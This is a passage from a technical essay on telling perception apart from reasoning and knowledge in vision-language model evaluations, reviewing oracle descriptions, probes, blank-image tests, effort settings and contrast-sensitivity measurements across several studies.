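| Knowledge | 30 | 94.3 |

A modest improvement in planning has the same effect as nearly doubling perception or tripling knowledge. Knowledge is the least likely explanation, since the prompt contains no facts about any subject and could at most help the model use what it already knows.

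The scores for individual subjects, in per cent, narrow things down a little:

| Subject | Chain of thought | MARP | MARP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 74.07 | 68.84 | 78.93 |
| Social science | 56.85 | 58.44 | 65.13 |
| Physical commonsense | 90.00 | 86.67 | 92.22 |
| Algebra | 39.29 | 39.29 | 43.57 |
| Geometry | 28.75 | 37.50 | 41.25 |
| Mathematical theory | 23.81 | 33.33 | 33.33 |

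In geometry, MARP had already produced 8.75 of the 12.5 points gained, without any instructions about perception or knowledge. In mathematical theory, it had produced the whole gain, but that gain may be very small, since the percentages are consistent with a rise from five to seven correct answers out of only 21. The new instructions seem to matter more in natural and social science, where MARP++ beat MARP by 10.1 and 6.7 points. But those questions require both subject knowledge and a correct reading of the image, so the gains could come from either.

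Splitting a task into more steps doesn't reliably help either. Least-to-most prompting, which has the model break a question into smaller ones and solve them in turn, lowered the total to 65.88%, although it gave the best geometry score, 45.00%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower total to too many sub-questions, with more than ten in over 43% of cases. MARP++'s cap on the number of steps may therefore have contributed to its gain through better planning.

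A fairer test would keep the planning instructions fixed and compare four prompts: one with neither new instruction, two with one instruction each, and one with both. That would show which instruction raised the score. It still wouldn't show that the perception instruction improved perception, because splitting perception into steps also changes the plan.

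## Separating seeing from reasoning by experiment

Evaluators can also keep the instructions fixed and change the input. The most direct way is to add an oracle description, a correct text version of what the image shows. For the freight chart, it would list the four countries and their figures. If the model now gets the total right, perception was probably the obstacle, but if it still gets the total wrong, the problem is probably its knowledge or reasoning.

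### Reasoning from the wrong picture

Wu and colleagues used oracle descriptions to test whether training improves perception as much as reasoning. Their models transcribe each image before solving the problem, but checking the solution against the transcription can overstate their reasoning ability, because a misreading can make the problem easier.

In graph colouring, one of the two tasks, the image shows dots joined by lines, and the model must colour the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, using as few colours as possible. Suppose A, B, C and D are the corners of a square, with a diagonal from A to C. The graph needs three colours, because A, B and C are all joined to each other. A model that misses the diagonal can use only two, colouring A and C red and B and D blue. This solution is correct for the graph the model read, but in the real graph the diagonal joins two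 red dots. In Sudoku, the other task, misreading one digit can instead make the puzzle unsolvable, for example by putting two 7s in the same row.

Wu and colleagues therefore replace the model's transcription of each image with the correct one and have the model reason again. Perception accuracy is the share of images that the model transcribes exactly. Reasoning accuracy is the share of problems it solves from the correct transcription, and end-to-end accuracy is the share it solves from its own transcription. The image stays in the input, so the model can still use it while reasoning.

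Exact transcription is a strict standard. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, so a model that reads each cell correctly 99% of the time would transcribe only 44% of grids without a mistake, assuming its errors are independent.

### What training improved

Wu and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, on 500 problems of each kind. The graphs had seven to nine dots, and the Sudoku grids used images of handwritten digits. Both models started with perception and reasoning scores near zero.

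The researchers then trained the models on 2,000 worked solutions per task. On Sudoku, reasoning accuracy rose by 43.6 points for Qwen and 44.8 for InternVL, while perception accuracy rose by only 9.8 and 0.2 points. On graph colouring, reasoning accuracy rose by 54.2 and 68.2 points, and perception again improved much less.

Despite their better reasoning, Qwen and InternVL solved only 6.4% and 0.8% of the Sudoku images. This suggests that perception was the bottleneck. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving transcription more weight in training. For Qwen on graph colouring, transcription had contributed just 1.3% of the error that standard training tries to reduce. A method that automatically balanced transcription and reasoning raised the Sudoku scores to 22.0% and 19.0%, which is good evidence for the diagnosis. However, for a fixed amount of training, more weight on perception meant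 smaller gains in reasoning.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers also improved reasoning more than perception. Adding a reward for accurate transcription raised end-to-end accuracy by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of the four combinations of model and task, but lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth.

### A check on the residual estimate

Wu and colleagues measured perception directly, so their experiments also provide a rare check on estimates of perception by subtraction or division. After reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 22.6% on perception, 31.0% on reasoning and 18.8% end to end in graph colouring. An evaluator who lacked the perception score and used the product rule would divide 18.8 by 31.0 and estimate perception at 61%, nearly three times the measured value.

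Part of the difference probably arises because small graphs are easier both to read and to colour, so the model's successes at the two tend to coincide. But a model can also solve a graph it has misread. If it misses the line from C to D in the example above, it may still happen to colour D blue, which is correct for the real graph. In one training run that went badly, Qwen transcribed 11 graphs exactly (2.2%) but solved 66 (13.2%), so at least 55 of the solutions followed an incorrect transcription.

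### Why the description must be complete

Wu and colleagues started with problems in text and drew the images from them, which guarantees that the text contains everything the task needs. A description written from an existing image can leave out something important. For example, if a description of a bar chart lists only the freight figures, a model can't use it to tell which bar is striped, and its failure would look like a reasoning problem.

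A description can also do part of the task for the model. "Landlocked Austria and Hungary moved 40 and 30 million tonnes" tells the model which countries are landlocked and selects the relevant bars. If the model then succeeds, the evaluator may blame perception for an earlier error on the image that came from a lack of knowledge.

On real-world benchmarks, Wu and colleagues could therefore compare only total scores. Balanced training raised the score by 3.3 points on one benchmark and 1.3 on another, and made no difference on a third.

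A stronger model could supply the missing description. On the puzzles, Wu and colleagues compared their models' transcriptions with those of Gemini 3 Flash. Agreement with Gemini correlated with true perception accuracy at about 0.96 on graph colouring and 0.72 to 0.75 on Sudoku. Final-answer correctness correlated with perception accuracy at only 0.35 to 0.43. However, an evaluator who relies on a stronger model will treat that model's misreadings as correct.

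### Recognising a thing and knowing about it

Text cannot fully replace a photograph, but an evaluator can still give the model the name of what the photograph shows. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses such names in a decision tree for questions such as where a moth is native or which country a palace is in.

Vo and colleagues first test whether the model recognises the thing. It must answer yes to the correct name and no to three other names of the same kind. One model placed Mukden Palace in Beijing instead of Shenyang, and when asked about the name, identified the building as the Forbidden City. They label this an "unknown entity". Another model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave its native range as North America instead of Europe and Asia.

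When a model recognises what an image shows but answers incorrectly, Vo and colleagues ask again with the same image and include the name in the question. If the model now answers correctly, they label the first error an "unrecallable fact", meaning that the model had the fact but didn't retrieve it from the image. If the model is still wrong, they label the error an "unknown fact".

They started with 6,300 questions about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 4,400 about plants and animals. They removed yes/no and either/or questions. They then replaced each photograph with a white canvas and removed every question that any of their four models still answered correctly. The two filters left 4,863 questions in the first set and 2,116 in the second.

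The table gives the range of outcomes across the four models, which are open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

| Outcome | Famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Correct answer | up to 34.9% | up to 20.8% |

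By this measure, most errors happen after the model has recognised the thing. But the shares apply only to the filtered questions. The white-canvas filter removes questions that a model can answer from the wording alone, probably including many whose answers the models know well. The remaining questions are therefore likely to require harder knowledge than the original set.

The recognition test is also lenient, because a model may confirm a name it could never have produced. If the photograph shows a tiger and the wrong names are "bat", "walrus" and "mouse", a vague impression of a big cat is enough to pass. If the model then answers a question about tigers only after reading the word "tiger", the tree records a failure of recall, although the model may never have identified which big cat the photograph showed.

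Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test even if its concept of the thing is too coarse. They also warn that the labels "should not be interpreted as causal ground truth" and that an error may have more than one source.

Recognition and recall may also be hard to separate inside the model. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that a model must represent a thing before it can recall a fact about it. According to Vo and colleagues' summary, recognition happens so late in the model's layers that it blocks recall of even well-known facts.

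### Help that matches the failure

Vo and colleagues also used the tree to choose a remedy. They trained small classifiers to predict the outcome from the model's internal state before it answered, and GPT-5 then provided the matching help. For an unknown entity, it gave the name and a short description. For an unrecallable fact, it rewrote the question to include the name the model itself had suggested. For an unknown fact, it supplied relevant facts. GPT-5 also repaired images that Vo and colleagues had deliberately degraded until the model no longer recognised their contents.

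Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 6.3% to 45.6% on plants and animals. In most cases, the largest part of the gain came from questions on which GPT-5 supplied facts.

The gain is weak evidence that the labels are right. Relevant facts would probably help with many of these questions regardless of what caused the error, and the paper's main text reports no comparison with mismatched help. The classifiers also barely distinguished unknown facts from unrecallable ones. The best type of classifier averaged 53.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 49.8 for random predictions.

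### Removing or changing the image

Vo and colleagues used the white canvas to filter questions, but researchers can also remove the image to measure how much of a score depends on it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave models the usual questions with blank images. One model picked the nearer of two objects 65.3% of the time with the real image and 59.7% with a blank one, so most of its score is not evidence of perception.

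Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, instead tested the language model used in LLaVA-1.5 without any image input. On questions about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, it scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing. LLaVA-1.5 itself, which had the images, scored 63.0%, so almost all of the difference must depend on information from the images.

Even so, a model that needs the image may use it only to recognise a familiar example. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, and a model may recognise the picture and answer "equal" from memory. Lengthening one line makes that answer wrong. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on altered illusions and found that many kept the same answer when the visual evidence changed. A blank image would not reveal this recall, because it gives the model nothing to recognise.

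### Looking for the answer inside the model

All these tests rely on the model's answers, so they can't reveal information that the model encoded but didn't use. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal image features while leaving the model unchanged. To check whether the features distinguish dog breeds, for example, they train the probe on the features of labelled photographs and then test it on new ones. If the probe identifies the breeds accurately, the features contain enough information to tell them apart.

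Chandhok and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. A probe on the encoder's features identified the breed in 91.9% of photographs, and a probe on the features passed to the language model did so in 88.7%. The model itself answered correctly only 19.9% of the time. As a control, they also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. A probe that did well on those would be learning arbitrary answers from its training data, so its success on real labels would be weak evidence about the features.

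Fu and colleagues mostly avoided training by comparing encoder features directly. For example, one task was to find which of four points in one picture matched a marked point in another, and they chose the point whose features were most similar to those of the marked point. Only the question about which object was nearer required a trained component. The table gives their results, in per cent, for the encoder DINOv2 and a vision-language model that used DINOv2 unchanged.

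| Task | Encoder features | Model's answer | Answer with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Find the nearer object | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Match artistic style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

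The encoder features did better on every task, often by a wide margin. Fu and colleagues found that most of the information was also still present inside the language model. They then trained the encoder, the language model and the connection between them separately, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, which suggests that the main problem was how the language model used the information.

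Of the four encoders that Fu and colleagues compared, DINOv2 had the best features on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it never gave the best answers. A developer who chose an encoder by the answers alone would have rejected DINOv2.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* compares features and answers question by question. For artistic style, the features were right and the model was wrong on 33.3% of questions. Some of this is luck, because each question has only two options. The model was wrong on 46.2% of questions, and random guesses would have been right on half of those, or 23.1% of the total. The evidence is stronger for matching similar images, where the model was wrong on 20.7% of questions and the features were right on most of those, or 18.5% of the total.

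Models can sometimes use such information with a little help. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) raised the accuracy of several model families, without additional training, by highlighting the parts of the image that their deeper layers already focused on.

### Why a failed probe doesn't prove absence

For spatial relations, Chandhok and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, but a probe on the encoder's features reached only 50.5%. They conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that the language model makes up for some of the loss because its training included many spatial examples.

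A language model can learn from training how to use information about position, but not where the objects are in a new picture. Since guessing gives only 25%, the features must have contained more spatial information than the probe could extract. One likely reason is that Chandhok and colleagues averaged the features of all the patches before applying the probe, which can blur the positions of objects. Their probe was also limited to weighting and adding features, whereas a language model can combine them in more complex ways over many layers.

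A probe may also miss information because it is applied at the wrong position. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B to match parts of real objects across two photographs. The model was right 43.8% of the time, and a probe at the position where it produces its answer did no better, at 43.3%. But comparing the features at the marked points was 16.3 points more accurate than using a probe at the answer position.

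Successful probe results also need careful interpretation. When the task was to match exact copies of a shape, the model scored 41%, a probe at the answer position scored 64%, and a comparison of the marked shapes scored 100%. The perfect score shows little beyond the fact that the copies had identical pixels. The comparison was also given the shapes' locations, which the model has to find for itself.

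The 64% doesn't measure what the model uses either. When Zhang removed or amplified the signal the probe found, the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. A small amount of training gives better evidence that a model could use its information. When Zhang trained only the few components that compare the two images (0.02% of the model's parameters), accuracy on real objects rose by 25 to 28 points.

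### How the language model repairs what the encoder missed

The encoder and the language model also share some of the work of perception. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied how models identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. A model may not recognise a few patches of fur as an ear until it relates them to the rest of the cat. The researchers blocked this exchange of information between patches in the encoder, the language model, or both, then checked how strongly the internal representation of the ear patches pointed to the word "ear".

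Blocking the exchange only in the language model made little difference, but blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made identification much worse. When Takishita and colleagues blocked it only in the encoder, the language model largely recovered the missing information. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, blocking the last six of the encoder's 24 layers had almost no effect. The language model couldn't fully compensate when the early layers were blocked, and smaller language models recovered less. These models are older, and the experiment used an internal measure, not the share of questions answered correctly.

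A better language model could raise the limit of perception without any change to the encoder, which is a problem for the combination law because the law treats that limit as independent of the others. An evaluator who probed only a damaged encoder could also wrongly conclude that the model had lost an ability that its language model would restore.

Text can affect perception too. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, when a sentence before the image correctly said that it showed a highway at night, the features' score for picking out objects rose from 63.4 to 68.2. A sentence with the wrong time and place lowered the score to 62.1. An oracle description placed before an image could therefore improve the model's perception as well as replace it. Wu and colleagues avoid this by placing their description after the image, where it can't change the visual tokens.

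Zhang found that combining two tasks caused extra errors, even when both were easy. Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name a marked shape in one image, and it could always find a named shape in another. Multiplying the two success rates gives an expected score of about 82% on the combined task, but the model scored 63%.

### What each method calls perception

The methods in these studies give different values partly because they count different things as perception.

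| Method | What counts as perception | How the value can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transcription | Writing down every line or digit correctly | Too low if the task doesn't need every detail |
| Recognition test | Accepting the right name and rejecting three wrong ones | Too high if a rough impression is enough |
| Image removal | Doing better with the image than without it | Also depends on knowledge and reasoning |
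| Probe or feature comparison | Extracting the answer from the model's features | Can include unused information or miss information in a complex form |

On the same dog photographs, an evaluator could estimate LLaVA-1.5's perception at 92% using a probe or 20% using the model's answers. The probe requires only that the model's features separate the breeds, but to answer correctly, the model must also connect those features with the breeds' names. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds.

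The perception term in the combination law depends on the information the model can use in its reasoning. Comparing scores with and without an oracle description comes closest to measuring this, provided the description is complete. To find a limit, the evaluator would still have to repeat the comparison at several levels of difficulty.

Even with a clear scale, the limit depends on what counts as a correct reading. Suppose a model reads each line in a graph correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. At a 90% threshold, its limit is ten lines if the evaluator requires a perfect transcription and 53 lines if the evaluator allows one mistake per graph.

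## Whether perception is stable enough to treat as a constant

Even after evaluators agree on what counts as a correct reading, they can apply a perception limit from one test to another only if the limit stays roughly the same. It could vary between kinds of visual task, between nearly identical questions, or as a model works through a long chain of thought. It could also vary between models, which matters if an evaluator uses one constant for several of them.

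### Differences between visual skills

Perception involves several skills, and current models are much better at some than at others. Su and colleagues sorted their 2,876 questions into 21 skills. The table shows the percentage of questions that the three strongest models answered correctly in at least one of three attempts.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max | Seed-Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
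| Recognising shapes | 89.9 | 84.2 | 79.8 |
| Tracing lines | 84.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 |
| Perceiving colours | 65.4 | 69.2 | 53.8 |
| Recognising characters | 53.9 | 66.9 | 59.5 |
| Counting | 27.5 | 22.9 | 26.0 |

A single constant for "questions about images" would underestimate perception of shapes and overestimate counting. It could also put the models in the wrong order. GPT-6 Astra beats Qwen at recognising shapes but is 13 points behind at recognising characters, so an evaluator who measured perception on shapes would pick the wrong model for reading labels.

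Narrowing the scenario to one broad category doesn't make perception constant. In the category of reading text in images, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4% on the layout of text and 45.3% on its content. Reading the freight chart takes several skills at once. If the chart identified the countries by colour in a legend, the perception limit could change even with the same figures and question.

Some of the spread in scores may come from the questions. Su and colleagues had no common scale of difficulty for the 21 skills, so a low score on counting may partly reflect harder pictures, such as the one with 106 matching rings. Their filter may also have removed more easy questions from some skills than from others.

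Another apparent difference between skills is partly due to guessing. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about illusions and odd images, such as a hand with six fingers. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, scored 97% on geometric and spatial illusions and 24% on odd images. But GPT-4-Turbo, which received only the text of the questions, scored 61% and 3%. Many of the geometric questions were evidently easy to guess, while the obvious guess for the odd images ("five fingers") was wrong. The gap between o4-mini's two scores therefore overstates the difference in what it could see.

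These results are evidence against treating perception as constant across images in general. Perception could still be constant for one skill, such as reading the heights of bars, as long as the new images are about as hard as the old ones.

### Nearly identical questions

*Humanity's First Exam* tests how far that condition holds. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. In one family, the model sees signs with coloured letters and must give the colour of each word's second letter, each word's third letter, every vowel, or each word's second consonant, depending on the version. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt.

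Failing one version mostly doesn't make a model much more likely to fail the others, though it should if the model had one limit for such signs. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one version and solved the other three on all six runs. Gemini 4 Carbon had an 80.5% chance of answering all four versions correctly in four runs each, only slightly higher than the 77.4% expected if failures on the different versions were unrelated. These figures include families without images.

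Different models tend to fail on the same version of a prompt. In one family of prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same one. The models failed 78 of 108 runs on that prompt (28% accuracy), but only 11 of 324 runs on the other three (97% accuracy). Pooling all four prompts gives an accuracy of 79%, which isn't close to the accuracy on any of them.

A label like "spatial relations" doesn't capture what makes that prompt hard. A constant could still predict the average score on a new test with the same mix of easy and hard prompts. It would predict the result on a particular question poorly, and it would fail if the new test had more of the hard prompts.

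The way the researchers chose the prompts probably exaggerates this unevenness. They kept a version only if at least one of seven models failed it in four attempts, which favours prompts with some peculiarity that makes models fail. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the selection didn't target those models directly, but they may share weaknesses with the older ones. Versions of an ordinary question probably differ less in difficulty.

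### Differences between models

*Humanity's First Exam* provides strong evidence against fitting a constant for perception on one model and applying it to another. An evaluator might do this because the definition of a scenario covers the tasks, inputs and prompts but not the model. The paper's main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of a family's four versions four times. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.0 points lower on families with images than on text-only families, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.4 points lower.

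This score magnifies differences between models, because small error rates add up over 16 answers. With independent errors, a model that is right 99% of the time would pass 85% of families, and one that is right 97% of the time would pass 61%. Still, adding images clearly lowers performance more for some models than for others, so each model needs its own constant.

The kinds of mistakes models make seem to vary much less. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about images and videos that require an inference from what is visible, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly. The researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models into 11 main causes, plus a category for responses that gave no definite answer.

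The cause of a failure depended on the subject and the medium, and hardly at all on the model. On questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Misjudging size caused 62% of failures on questions about whether something would fit or work. On questions about what would happen next, 42% of failures came from misreading which way something was facing. Perception errors accounted for 66% of the failures on images and 38% on videos.

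If this is right, it makes sense to use one constant for each scenario, defined by subject and medium, because models face the same obstacle within it. Images and videos would need separate constants. Even so, the scores suggest that the obstacle is larger for some models than for others.

The labels are weaker evidence than you would expect from their number. Claude Opus 5 assigned them after reading the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. The question and correct answer are the same for every model, which would make the labels more likely to agree even if the models had failed for different reasons. Guo and colleagues also rejected questions that could be answered just by looking closely at the image, so we can learn little about pure perception from their results.

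Perception's share of failures also depends on how errors are classified. Guo and colleagues classify "missed the decisive cue" as a failure to infer something the scene only implies, but in the wider sense of perception used here, missing a visible cue is arguably a perception error. Counting it as one would raise perception's share of all failures from 53% to 75% and shrink the difference between images and videos from 28 points to 15.

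The finding that 73% of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were perceptual also relies on a model's labels. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, read one wrong answer from each model on each prompt that model failed, along with the image, and labelled the cause. Gemini 4 Carbon, another tested model, labelled the same answers and chose the same cause 84% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The labels are fairly repeatable, but both models could be making the same mistakes, and people only spot-checked the results.

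Shared failures are better evidence because they need no labels. In an earlier round of tests by Su and colleagues, all eight models failed the same 16.0% of questions on all three attempts. Among counting questions, the share was 61.8%. Removing the easy questions will have raised both figures, but it doesn't explain why counting is so much worse. Models from different developers seem to share a weakness in counting.

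A constant also depends on how the model receives the material. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher on videos when it could see up to 500 frames of each video instead of 10. They also ran several models inside agent software with tools for inspecting images more closely, such as cropping and zooming. Across four combinations of model and software, failures fell from 944 to 759. But the models treated things that overlap in a flat picture as if they were lined up in space almost as often as before (101 cases, down from 102). An evaluator who measured perception without tools would therefore need a new constant for a model that has them, and the correction would vary by skill.

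### Changing the amount of reasoning

Evaluators often want to know how much a model would gain from more reasoning. Treating perception as a constant helps answer this only if perception stays the same when the reasoning changes. Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they think before answering, and *Humanity's First Exam* compares scores at different settings. The table shows the percentage chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right.

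| Model | Mathematics, low effort | Mathematics, highest effort | Vision, low effort | Vision, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5 | 93.3 | 62.1 | 47.9 |

Reducing the effort lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42.4 points in mathematics, a category that also includes following rules and sorting lists, but by only 3.1 points in vision. The average drop across all 18 models was about 23 points in mathematics and 4 in vision.

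This result is the best evidence here for treating perception as a constant. If perception is stable and much weaker than reasoning, a change in reasoning should hardly affect the score on visual tasks. Under the combination law, a model with a perception limit of 5 and a reasoning limit of 60 has a joint limit of 4.6, and halving the reasoning limit lowers the joint limit only to 4.3. The weakest-link rule would explain the pattern just as well, so the result supports the constant more than the law.

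Some models differed greatly from the average. More effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's vision score by 19.8 points and lowered Gemini 4 Hydrogen's by 14.2. Eight of the 18 models did worse on vision at their highest setting than at low effort. There are only 51 vision families, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way for the two Gemini models, and most of the small changes are probably noise. Claude's gain is harder to dismiss as noise. The model may have examined the images more carefully, or the vision questions may have required some reasoning.

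A stable average can also hide changes that cancel out. Hou and colleagues found that asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step raised its average score on their illusions only from 48.0% to 49.0%. But its score on still pictures that seem to move rose by 14.8 points, and its score on illusions that depend on grouping parts into a whole fell by 6.2 points. The gain on the still pictures probably had little to do with perception, because a model can reason, without looking, that a still picture doesn't move. The text-only GPT-4-Turbo scored 88% on those questions.

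### Losing sight of the image

More reasoning could make perception worse if a model gradually stops using the image. Tian, Zou and colleagues tested this in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) on three open-weight reasoning models of about 7 billion parameters each. They interrupted the chain of thought at commas, full stops and line breaks, and made the model answer immediately.

Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on vision, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which cancelled most of the gain from reasoning. GPT-5 attributed 55.23% of the wrong answers from one of the models, Vision-R1, to perception and 33.05% to logic.

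Tian and colleagues report that stopping earlier could have corrected 32.35% of the perception errors, but elsewhere they say that most of those errors were recoverable. The two statements are consistent only if 32.35% is a share of all errors, which would mean that 59% of the perception errors were recoverable.

Both figures are generous because they count an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. A model that wavered between the options would sometimes get credit by luck, and nobody could pick the right stopping point without already knowing the answer. The fall of about 2 points is a better guide to the net harm.

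To find the cause, Tian and colleagues measured how much of the model's attention went to the visual tokens as it wrote. Attention is the weight the model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. In the single example they show, the image's share fell almost to zero. They then reinserted the image at four points in the reasoning. Attention to it jumped each time, and average accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. This is better evidence than the drop in attention because it shows that changing the model's access to the image changes its answers. However, the effect is small and the models are old.

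As the model reasons, it makes less use of the visual tokens. This is enough to lower the perception limit in the combination law, even though the tokens don't change.

If perception declines with the length of the reasoning, the law's independence premise is false. Take the earlier model with limits of 10 for planning, 15 for operations, 30 for knowledge and 20 for perception, and a joint limit of 4. Suppose that a longer chain of thought doubles the planning limit to 20. The outcome depends on what happens to perception:

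| Perception limit after the change | Joint limit |
|---|---|
| 20 (unchanged) | 5.0 |
| 12 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 |

In the last row, the loss in perception cancels the gain in planning. An evaluator who assumed perception was constant would see the joint limit stay at 4 and conclude that the longer reasoning had not improved planning.

The decline doesn't seem to be universal. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 10 of the 18 models did better on vision at their highest effort, and only Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a large drop. It used an average of 13,775 reasoning tokens at its highest effort and 601 at low effort. We would expect such a drop if attention to the image fades during long reasoning, but the benchmark didn't measure attention, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 20.7 points with almost as much reasoning.

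Evaluators could test whether a given model's perception is stable with a technique that Tian and colleagues used for training. They had GPT-5 write true and false claims about each image without seeing the question, then inserted the claims at random points in the model's reasoning and asked the model whether each was true. They rewarded correct judgements, giving more weight to later ones. An evaluator could use the same claims to plot accuracy against the length of the reasoning so far. Steady accuracy would support treating perception as a constant, and any decline would show how quickly the perception limit changes.

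### Giving perception its own scale

An evaluator could also avoid treating perception as a constant by measuring a perceptual skill on a scale of difficulty, as multiplication can be made harder by adding digits. Psychologists have long done this for contrast, the difference between the light and dark parts of an image. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) applied the psychologists' method to eight open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

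They made images of random noise and filtered them so that the light and dark patches were coarse in some images and fine in others. For each level of coarseness, they used 160 levels of contrast, from none to 0.8. They then asked the model whether there was a pattern in the image and recorded how often it answered yes. To these answers they fitted a Weibull curve:

P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

P(c) is the probability that the model answers yes at contrast c. The constant α sets where the curve rises, and β sets how steeply. The threshold is the contrast at which the model answers yes half the time, and its sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. For example, with α = 0.1 and β = 2, the threshold is about 0.083 and the sensitivity is 12.

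Sensitivity is a capability limit in the sense used here. If we define difficulty as 1 divided by contrast, so that fainter patterns are harder, this model's limit is 12, the hardest level at which it still detects the pattern half the time. If we required detection 90% of the time, the limit would be 6.6.

Even for this very simple task, the limit changes with the coarseness of the pattern, and how it changes differs between models, even between two sizes of the same model. The curve of limit against coarseness had a correlation of 0.86 with the human curve for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, but only 0.31 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

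The measurements seem relevant to ordinary images. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested two InternVL3 models on photographs with detail removed at one level of coarseness at a time, keeping the total change to the pixels equal. Classification accuracy fell most when the missing detail was at the level where the models were most sensitive to contrast.

The threshold depends on how readily the model says yes, because the test asks yes-or-no questions. The fitted curve assumes that a model never reports a pattern in a blank image, so a model that often does will appear to have good eyesight. Showing two images and asking which one contains the pattern would reduce this problem. The contrast steps are also coarse for very sensitive models. They are about 0.005 apart, so sensitivities of 100 and 200 correspond to neighbouring levels.

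The wording of the question also matters. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues used 25 versions, replacing "pattern" with words such as "design" or "motif", adding words such as "visible", or changing the word order. The InternVL2.5 models often changed their answers with the wording, while LLaVA-1.5-7B was more consistent. Some of this variation is reasonable, because one version asks whether there is "a noise" in the image, and a model could fairly answer yes to that and no to "a design". Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, since a model that always answered yes would be perfectly consistent.

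The researchers averaged over the 25 wordings to get one curve per model, but an evaluator who wants to use the result in the combination law should keep the spread across wordings. Suppose three reasonable wordings give thresholds of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10, and hence sensitivities of 20, 12.5 and 10. If the evaluator uses these sensitivities directly as normalised perception limits, and the model's other abilities have a combined limit of 5, the joint limit is 4.0, 3.6 or 3.3, depending only on the wording.

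## What the data can determine, and when to report a range

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and assumptions fix it to a single value. Otherwise, several values predict the same scores, and more scores of the same kind can't show which value is right. Perception is often not identifiable from test scores, even when a fitted model gives a precise-looking estimate.

### When every question needs the same perception

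Suppose a test uses freight charts that are all equally easy to read, and a model reads each one correctly with probability s. The grading program accepts a share g of the model's answers and rejects the rest because of their format, whatever the question. If the model reasons correctly on question j with probability rⱼ, and the product rule holds, then

accuracy on question j = g × s × rⱼ

Even an evaluator who knew every rⱼ could work out only the product g × s. If that product is 0.72, the model may read 90% of charts correctly and lose a fifth of its answers to formatting, read 80% correctly and lose a tenth, or read 72% correctly and lose none. Testing it on more charts of the same kind, however many, would not show which of these is true.

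Charts of varying difficulty would help. The model will almost never misread charts that print their values in large type, so its accuracy on those charts is close to g × rⱼ. If g turns out to be 0.8, s must be 0.9 on the ordinary charts.

An evaluator can treat perception as a constant only if it is stable across the scenario, but then the data can't separate it from anything else that is stable. In the combination law, scores from the scenario determine only the sum z + k, where k is the constant term that Chen and colleagues dropped. For a sum of 1/12, the hidden limit, 1/z, is 12 if k is 0, 15 if k is 1/60, and 24 if k is 1/24.

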